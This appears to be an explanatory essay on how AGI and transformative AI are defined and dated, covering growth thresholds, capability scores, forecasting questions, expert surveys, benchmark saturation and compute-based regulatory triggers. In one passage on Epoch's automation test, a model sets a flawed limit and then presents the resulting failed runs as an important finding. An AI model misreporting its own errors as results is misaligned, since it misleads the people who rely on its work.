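|---|---|
| Capital would replace labour easily | Ambiguous, with an elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth would speed up | No, it has slowed since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income would rise | Yes, slowly |
| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital would make up more of all capital | Yes, slowly |
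| Gains that official figures miss in computing would show up in other industries | No |

In the model, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. The share was around 40% and rising by half a percentage point a year, so Nordhaus estimated that it would reach 80% around 2100. This date is weak evidence about AI now because he published it before the systems that people have since called AGI existed, and because he assumed the share would rise at a constant rate, when it should accelerate if his own model of the singularity is right. Extrapolation has also produced dates that were too early. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

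The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new figures. But a growth threshold measures only change that makes the economy grow. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, growth would fall, and by this measure transformative AI would not have arrived.

### What the systems can do

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares this with other proposals. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would ask an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak would send a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee. A system that passed Suleyman and Bhaskar's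 test could easily fail Wozniak's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choosing between such tests means deciding which abilities are worth having.

According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle. The framework leaves out physical tasks. It places the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had meant by AGI.

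*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
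| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total depends on the weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests weights that include 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed, which would give GPT-5 a score of about 64%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area, so strengths cannot fully make up for a severe weakness. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because it scored zero for storing memories.

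All these methods give a system 100% only if it has full marks in every ability. The choice of weights therefore changes how close AGI seems, but it would change the date of arrival only if people settled for less than 100%. They might well do so, since a system could be far better than most adults at nine of the abilities and fall slightly short on the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

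In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a very different threshold, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. A capable model in a data centre would not be enough, because companies would also have to build and deploy the machinery. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the work, but nobody is sure whether the few people still involved are replaceable.

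| Definition | Counts as arrived when | When people could know |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short definition | AI sets off a change as large as the industrial revolution | Once the change is under way, perhaps decades later |
| Karnofsky's jobs test | AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 at human cost | When someone tests the system |
| Nordhaus's singularity | Growth passes 20% a year | When the annual figures come out |
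| OpenAI's AGI | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | After people agree which work counts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A system scores 100% | When graders finish and agree |
| Cotra's self-sufficient population | AI could survive and multiply without people | After the ambiguous period |

A Google DeepMind team treated AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence in its June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI*, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report. The team argues that AI could become superintelligent even if no single system exceeded human level, because more computing power would allow vast numbers of copies to work together.

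### When did the industrial revolution begin?

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, whose date is uncertain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the conventional dates, from the mid-eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. They also cite a scheme that starts in 1770, when British industry began to switch from water power to coal.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put the start of productivity growth in England much earlier. Wages can be misleading evidence of productivity growth because they also change with population. When plague killed much of the population, the survivors earned more because each had more land, even though nobody had found a better way of working. Wages fell again as the population recovered. The economists allowed for these swings and estimated productivity from 1250 to 1870. They found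 no growth before 1600, then 2% a decade until 1800, and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

Other versions of their paper also put the start in 1600, but the date of the later acceleration varies. One version of *When Did Growth Begin?* has growth of 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) has growth of 4% a decade until 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration.

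Other measures give different dates. Rapid population growth kept real wages stagnant in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and many workers would therefore have seen little sign of a revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land, rather than to faster productivity growth.

The slow phase was easy to overlook, but its total effect was large. Growth of 2% a decade for two centuries raises productivity by almost half, while 5% a decade for fifty years raises it by 28%. An observer in 1650 with perfect records would have found a rise of only 10% since 1600, which much larger swings in wages would have obscured. If AI changes the economy as gradually as whatever began in England in 1600, people living through the change will not be able to date its start, which may already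 have happened.

This weakens Karnofsky's definition only slightly, because he uses the industrial revolution as a measure of size, and economic historians who disagree about when it started can still agree that it was enormous. But "comparable" could refer to the speed of growth, the increase in that speed, or the total change. Growth during the industrial revolution was slow. Productivity rose by 5% a decade, or about 0.5% a year, half the American rate between 2000 and 2014, which Nordhaus considers sluggish. That was two and a half times as fast as before, but if AI sped up a world economy growing by 3% a year as much, the new rate would be 7.5%, far below Nordhaus's threshold. Only the total change over about two centuries was as vast as Muehlhauser's charts suggest, and a definition based on that total could take just as long to apply.

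The agricultural revolution is no easier to use, because farming spread so unevenly.

### Is AGI a milestone, and is it here?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of AI ability will produce sudden effects across the economy, because people and institutions take decades to adapt to a new general-purpose technology. An announcement that AGI had arrived would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to change their plans. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* similarly predicts that some company will declare it has built AGI, people will argue over whether it counts, and "the outside world will look basically the same as the day before".

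This is convincing for hospitals, schools and law firms, which would have to reorganise themselves around the technology, but less so for AI research, where the companies building the systems are also keen to use them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can do all AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better successors. Such a system could affect AI quickly even if the rest of the economy adapted slowly.

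Unlike a general label, Cotra's threshold also helps in assessing the risk that AI systems will kill everyone. Systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, so signs of growing self-sufficiency would bear directly on that risk. She tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks almost invites people to water it down. She and the two critics can therefore agree that the label is poor but disagree on the factual question of whether any level of ability would have abrupt consequences.

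Some people say that AGI is already here. According to Planned Obsolescence, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed around the start of 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. That model is now a year old, so her example is weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

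Part of this disagreement is factual and can be tested, for example by having a model run a vending machine and counting the money it makes. But a failure there would not refute Ball, since OpenAI's definition requires AI to do better than people at *most* valuable work, not all of it. The two could agree on every test result and still give different answers unless they also agreed on whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, whether plumbing and nursing count, and whether the AI must beat an average worker or an expert.

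Aguilera Briones examined how far the answer depends on such choices. He took the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' score, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions because he had no evidence about how much labour the systems had replaced. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so another judge might sort some cases differently. But the variation in results comes largely from what the definitions measure, and it would persist until newer models met every definition.

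A simple way to sort such disputes is to describe the systems without the term AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model, people largely agreed on what the model could do and argued about what to call it. That dispute mostly disappears if nobody uses the word. Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on the word. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

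More facts about current systems would not settle every disagreement either. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ mainly in how they think technology develops over long periods. One side sees a history of accelerating progress that AI will continue, and the other doubts that pattern. Because they disagree about what will happen, future events can settle the question, but a better test of today's models may not.

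### Is AI speeding up Google DeepMind?

Two statements from one laboratory in late 2026 show how hard it can be to separate facts from definitions. In October, Google DeepMind released a model called Gemini 4 Argon, along with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had kept rising steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

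On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs by itself. Recursive AI had therefore not arrived in either month by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

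The statements could both be true if they use different baselines. Suppose the index rises 10 points every year. This year researchers working alone would have managed only 6 points because the easy ideas have run out, but AI supplies the other 4. The October statement is then correct because progress is no faster than before, and the November statement is also correct because progress would have been much slower without AI.

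They may also refer to different things. Kavukcuoglu partly credited AI for a faster release schedule, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Those models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. A laboratory can release more versions without improving its best system any faster.

Google DeepMind's statements about Argon are harder to reconcile. In October the laboratory attributed the model's unusually high score to computing power and investment. In November Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the whole run of Gemini 4 models, which began with Argon. AI may have helped the laboratory use its extra computing power, but the two explanations still differ on how much each cause mattered, and a better definition of "speed-up" would not settle that. Google DeepMind could learn more about AI's effect by randomly assigning comparable research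 projects to teams with and without AI help. Until someone does this, outsiders should believe that AI now does a lot of the work there but remain unsure how much faster the work goes.

### A date or an event

Geologists who wanted to treat the Anthropocene as an event said that it reached different places at different times and needed no official start. Transformative AI fits that description well, because Karnofsky defines it by a transition as large as the industrial revolution, which would probably reach programmers long before plumbers, and some countries long before others. AGI is more like an epoch, because a score of 100% or a passed test would give it a definite start.

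A sharp boundary for AI is easy to find if it only has to date records. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and machine-written text spread through web archives soon afterwards. A future historian could use that text much as a geologist uses plutonium, to tell whether a document collection comes from before or after the early 2020s. But the text would not show that society had changed, since it would date the collection just as well if chatbots had turned out to be a fad.

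Treating AI as an event avoids such false precision but can make a claim too vague to be wrong. The essay on jasmi.news says AI "is already arriving" in fits and starts, which would be true of almost any technology in use. A more informative claim has to name particular changes and date each one, as the AWG did in listing when signals such as lead and fly ash first appeared and when they later accelerated.

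Google DeepMind's case looks less puzzling when each signal is dated separately. By October 2026 AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but the capability index had not yet turned upwards, and it may never do so. A historian can record both signals without deciding in which year AI began to improve itself, but a forecaster who has promised a yes or no by a certain day has to choose in advance which signal will count.

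## How forecast questions fix a date

Two people who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035 could still disagree in 2036 about whether it did, unless they agreed on resolution criteria beforehand.

Writing the criteria often shows how vague the original claim was. Anthropic, for instance, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 and has described in several places what that means. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns these descriptions into a testable prediction and gives reasons to expect it to prove false. The deadline is now close, and without a testable version people could argue indefinitely about whether the prediction came true.

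### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and scores them against the outcome, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could pass without much trouble. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

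| Test | Model that Mollick credits | Problem with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | The contest last took place in 2019, so someone has to judge what is equivalent |
| Score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-3 | It must be a version on which people also score 90% |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams |
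| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None | Someone has to run the test |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader needs some knowledge of the world to see that "it" is the trophy.

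Mollick's count is generous because he credits three different models, while the question requires one "unified" system, meaning one that could, for example, also explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Newer models can probably pass all three of those tests, but the limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. When Metaculus opened the question in 2020, the limit was a sensible precaution against memorised answers. Developers now train models on vast amounts of web text, which contains many old exams, and they seldom publish a list of what they used. A model that is far better at mathematics than any school student could therefore fail the clause because its training data included too many SAT exams.

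The Atari clause delays the question's resolution because a company that sells AI to programmers and offices has little to gain from testing its best model on a video game from 1984. If a model could already explore the 24 rooms but nobody had tested it, the question would stay open, and the eventual resolution date would partly depend on when someone ran the test.

Not all forecasters expected this. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test as the hardest of the four clauses because it is the only one with judges who are trying to make the machine fail. Less than three years later, Mollick thought that clause had been met and only the game remained. At least one trader had noticed the problem and bet "no" on Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.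 That market dropped the four tests and relied on agreement among "industry experts" instead. Another trader refused to bet on those terms, considering industry experts biased.

Metaculus's harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. Again, one unified system has to do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio, and are trying hard to expose the machine;
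- average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each of them;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions.

Gema and colleagues checked the exam in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still fall short of the 75% that the exam clause requires in that subject. The Ferrari clause requires control of a robot, so a system that did all of its makers' research and programming would not count until it had also built the car.

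The question cannot resolve until a system has met all four clauses, so its date depends on the slowest one. Suppose each clause has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If those chances were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. They are not independent, because the same advances help with several clauses, so the real figure would lie between 41% and 80%. But if one clause had only a 30% chance, the chance for the whole question could not exceed 30%. Geologists, by contrast, can often find a boundary by its secondary markers if the primary one fails.

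Metaculus can resolve the question even if a clause has not been tested. It will accept a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date would then be the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the judgement came much later. Economists who date recessions also backdate turning points in this way. But a company might make such a statement for publicity or avoid one because of regulation.

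The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is still open, with a current estimate of 15 April 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. The copy on Manifold, with the same criteria but only 23 traders, has shown an expected date in 2036. Part of that gap may arise because an expected date is an average, so a small chance that the system takes until 2080 moves it years later but hardly changes a median.

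Some people think the harder question's criteria are too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* describes a hypothetical rigid system that meets all four criteria but cannot develop any truly new abilities. The market's price implied a 76% chance that the question is too weak, although only seven people had traded and the market's creator decides the outcome by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI. The criteria could well be both too strict and too lax, since they may exclude a highly intelligent system that cannot handle physical objects and admit an unintelligent one that can build a model car.

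### Tasks or occupations

Surveys of researchers have no resolution date, so nobody has to check an answer against the question's wording, but the wording still affects the answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

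Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap of about 70 years, because both questions were about feasibility. The gap is also hard to defend logically. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first.

One likely cause of the gap between 2047 and 2116 is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they already had a very hard case in mind. Many may also think of a job as more than the sum of its tasks. A journalist reporting when AI experts expect machines to outdo people could have cited the same survey for either date.

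The gap had appeared in earlier surveys too:

| Survey | Threshold | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task | about 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | about 2138 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figures, which come from 352 respondents, 21% of the researchers contacted. The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a threshold that looks much easier to meet. Machines had to do almost all of the tasks in an official US database of occupations better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The definition did not mention cost. Yet the answer, 2060, was nearly the same as the 2016 answer for every task. Respondents seem to have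 reacted more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact percentage, although they clearly thought about jobs and tasks differently.

The date for full automation also moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023. A forecast that can move so far in a year is weak evidence about the 22nd century. All of these answers predate the current generation of AI systems and are now mainly useful as a record of opinion.

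*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reviews five kinds of forecasters. It finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

### A panel that judges its own question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

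- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This definition is stricter than the 2019 one on quality, since the system has to beat very good workers, not just median ones. It is looser than Grace's on cost. An AI that did excellent legal work at three times a lawyer's pay would meet the panel's definition but not Grace's. Fixing the comparison at 2025 keeps the standard from rising as workers who use AI get better at their jobs. A footnote to the same post describes the threshold differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 95th percentile would satisfy the main definition and fail the one in the footnote.

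The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, which is too low to support the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050". By 2065 the overall chance is three-quarters of 80%, or 60%, so it reaches 50% between those years, probably in the late 2050s. The combined figures are approximate, because medians from different questions do not combine exactly. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

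A panel vote avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge* because panelists can weigh whatever evidence exists and ignore a test that nobody has run. But the date then depends on when opinion shifts. If a system met both conditions in 2035 but most panelists didn't accept that it had until 2038, the date would be 2038.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. Expecting 30% of a panel to say yes is different from giving the event a 30% chance of happening. Readers caught a mistake of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the panel's first results, and the institute revised the post and the underlying report.

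The 2026 survey asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as that of agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of "transformative AI". The experts gave AGI by 2039 only about a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from averages and the second from medians. But these experts appear to think that AI could well transform society before anything meets the institute's definition of AGI, so forecasts of the two are poor substitutes for each other.

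### A benchmark wears out

A benchmark score is much easier to judge than an effect on society. In the same survey, panelists forecast the results of a test by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The test measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

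A forecast about a benchmark score leaves little room for dispute over whether it came true, but a benchmark is a proxy and can stop tracking what people care about. One example is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released it in November 2024, when older tests had become too easy to separate the best models. At first, the best model solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check.

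*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位, covers the history of Tier 4. At launch the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By summer 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 90.2%. In September, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

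A forecast question about Tier 4 would have needed careful wording. In June 2026, after OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If all 19 originally had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the first version. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so the true maximum is unclear, but "95% on Tier 4" could have been impossible when the question was written. The wording would also have needed to distinguish "AI has solved every problem" from "a model scores 100%". By September, models had between them solved every problem across all attempts, but Astra had still not scored 100%.

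The computer checks only the final answer, so a model can score without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended, and the same mark can reflect very different abilities. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had tried numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Epoch has since made a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%, and the four other models solved none. The low score partly reflects the budget, and a laboratory that spent more on each problem could do better.

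Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the checklist they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the job over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs gave no answer, and then presented this as an important finding about the models. Hong and her colleagues count 65% as a failure because a person would have to find mistakes like this and redo the work.

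Hong (2026) describes the November round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

"None on any task" understates what AI can do. Before the October round, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks when models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. A fixed list would show progress better, and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, is closer to one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent when the index was released did 2.5% of the projects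 as well as a paid professional, and Claude Fable 5 later did 15.8%.

By autumn 2026 the leading models could solve nearly every problem in Tier 4, a test meant to last for years, but they still could not take over an ordinary job at Epoch, the organisation that ran it. Someone using Tier 4 as a stand-in for automated research would have dated its arrival to September, while someone using Epoch's checklist would have concluded that it had not yet arrived.

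### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to date the point at which AI can take over the work of improving AI. Its forecasts use three milestones.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | One author's median was late 2029, then mid-2028 |
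| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The other two are from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 10 November. Before then, Kokotajlo had expected superhuman AI researchers sooner than his co-authors did, but even he had given only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029.

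Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

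The single number is only a rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so by the same arithmetic AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. At the lower end, there would have been much less reason to revise the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The median date was February 2027 in the runs of their model that matched the speed-up of 1.7. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gave mid-2028. These methods share some evidence and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Still, their dates for this one definition differ by less than a year and a half, while the 2023 survey's two definitions gave dates about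 70 years apart.

The milestones suit the purpose well, since a company that no longer needed human researchers might improve its AI very quickly. But they are hard to observe, because no company is ever likely to have to choose between firing all its researchers and giving up AI. Judges would have to infer which it would prefer. The company's managers could make a reasonable guess long before outsiders could, and might have reasons not to share it.

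The group had earlier based its coding forecast on METR's measure of task length. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a task a model would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up those programmers, which is more directly related to the milestone but harder to measure than a test score.

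The November forecast for superhuman AI researchers also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies paused for most of 2027 and the milestone did not arrive, the forecast would not be wrong as long as people agreed that the pause was substantial. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also be compatible with Metaculus's estimate of 2030, because Metaculus's question requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari, which a superhuman AI researcher need not be able to do.

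### One invented history with several dates

An invented history whose facts nobody disputes can show how far definitions alone can move a date. In it, economists draw up a list of work tasks in 2025. AI can do 50% of them in 2027 and 90% in 2029. Employers take three years to put each new ability to use. The world economy grows by 3% a year through 2033 and by 12% a year from 2034.

| Rule for the arrival of transformative AI | Date | When people know |
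|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of the tasks | 2027 | When testers finish |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks | 2029 | When testers finish |
| Employers use AI for 90% of the tasks | 2032 | After a survey of employers |
| Growth exceeds 10% in one year | 2034 | 2035 |
| A five-year average of growth, centred on the year, exceeds 10% | 2035 | 2038 |
| Growth exceeds 20% in one year | Never | – |

The five-year average guards against a single unusual year, such as a rebound from a pandemic. For 2034 it covers 2032 to 2036 and is (3 + 3 + 12 + 12 + 12) ÷ 5, or 8.4%. For 2035 it covers 2033 to 2037 and is (3 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 12) ÷ 5, or 10.2%, the first value above 10%. The average moves the date by only one year, but people have to wait three years longer to learn it, because the figures for 2037 come out in 2038. The 20-year average for global warming causes a similar delay.

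If one forecaster in 2026 had written "90% of tasks by 2030" and another had written "no growth above 10% before 2033", both would have been right, though newspapers would probably have called the first an optimist and the second a sceptic. Some forecasters who appear to disagree now may also be making compatible predictions, and one way to find out is to ask each of them for dates under several rules. If they agree about what AI will be able to do but differ about growth, they disagree about how employers and economies will respond to it, and more benchmark results will not settle that.

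Small changes to the rules can also change the date. Suppose the list has 100 tasks, and in 2028 the economists add 50 harder ones that AI cannot yet do. In 2029 AI can do 90 of the 150 tasks, or 60%, so it no longer reaches the 90% milestone that year, although the technology is the same. If they drop tasks as AI masters them, as Epoch did with its charts, AI may never reach 90%. The growth rules have a similar weakness, because statistical offices revise their figures. If the first estimate for 2034 were 9.6% and the final one 12%, a question that used the first estimate would resolve a year later than one that used the final figure.

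The rules in the table suit different purposes, and none is the single correct one. Someone deciding what to study at university would care most about 2032, when employers have adopted AI for most of the listed work. A finance ministry planning its tax revenue would care about 2034. People worried about misuse of a powerful system would need to be ready by 2029 or earlier, when economic statistics would still look normal.

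## AI thresholds that trigger rules, and who declares them crossed

A forecast question that resolves in the wrong year does little harm, but a mistimed regulatory trigger can leave a dangerous AI system unregulated or impose needless paperwork on a harmless one. Lawmakers usually want the trigger to work before anyone has seen what the system can do, so most of them have based it on the amount of computation used to train the model.

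### Counting operations

The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵, operations.

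| Rule | Threshold in operations | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
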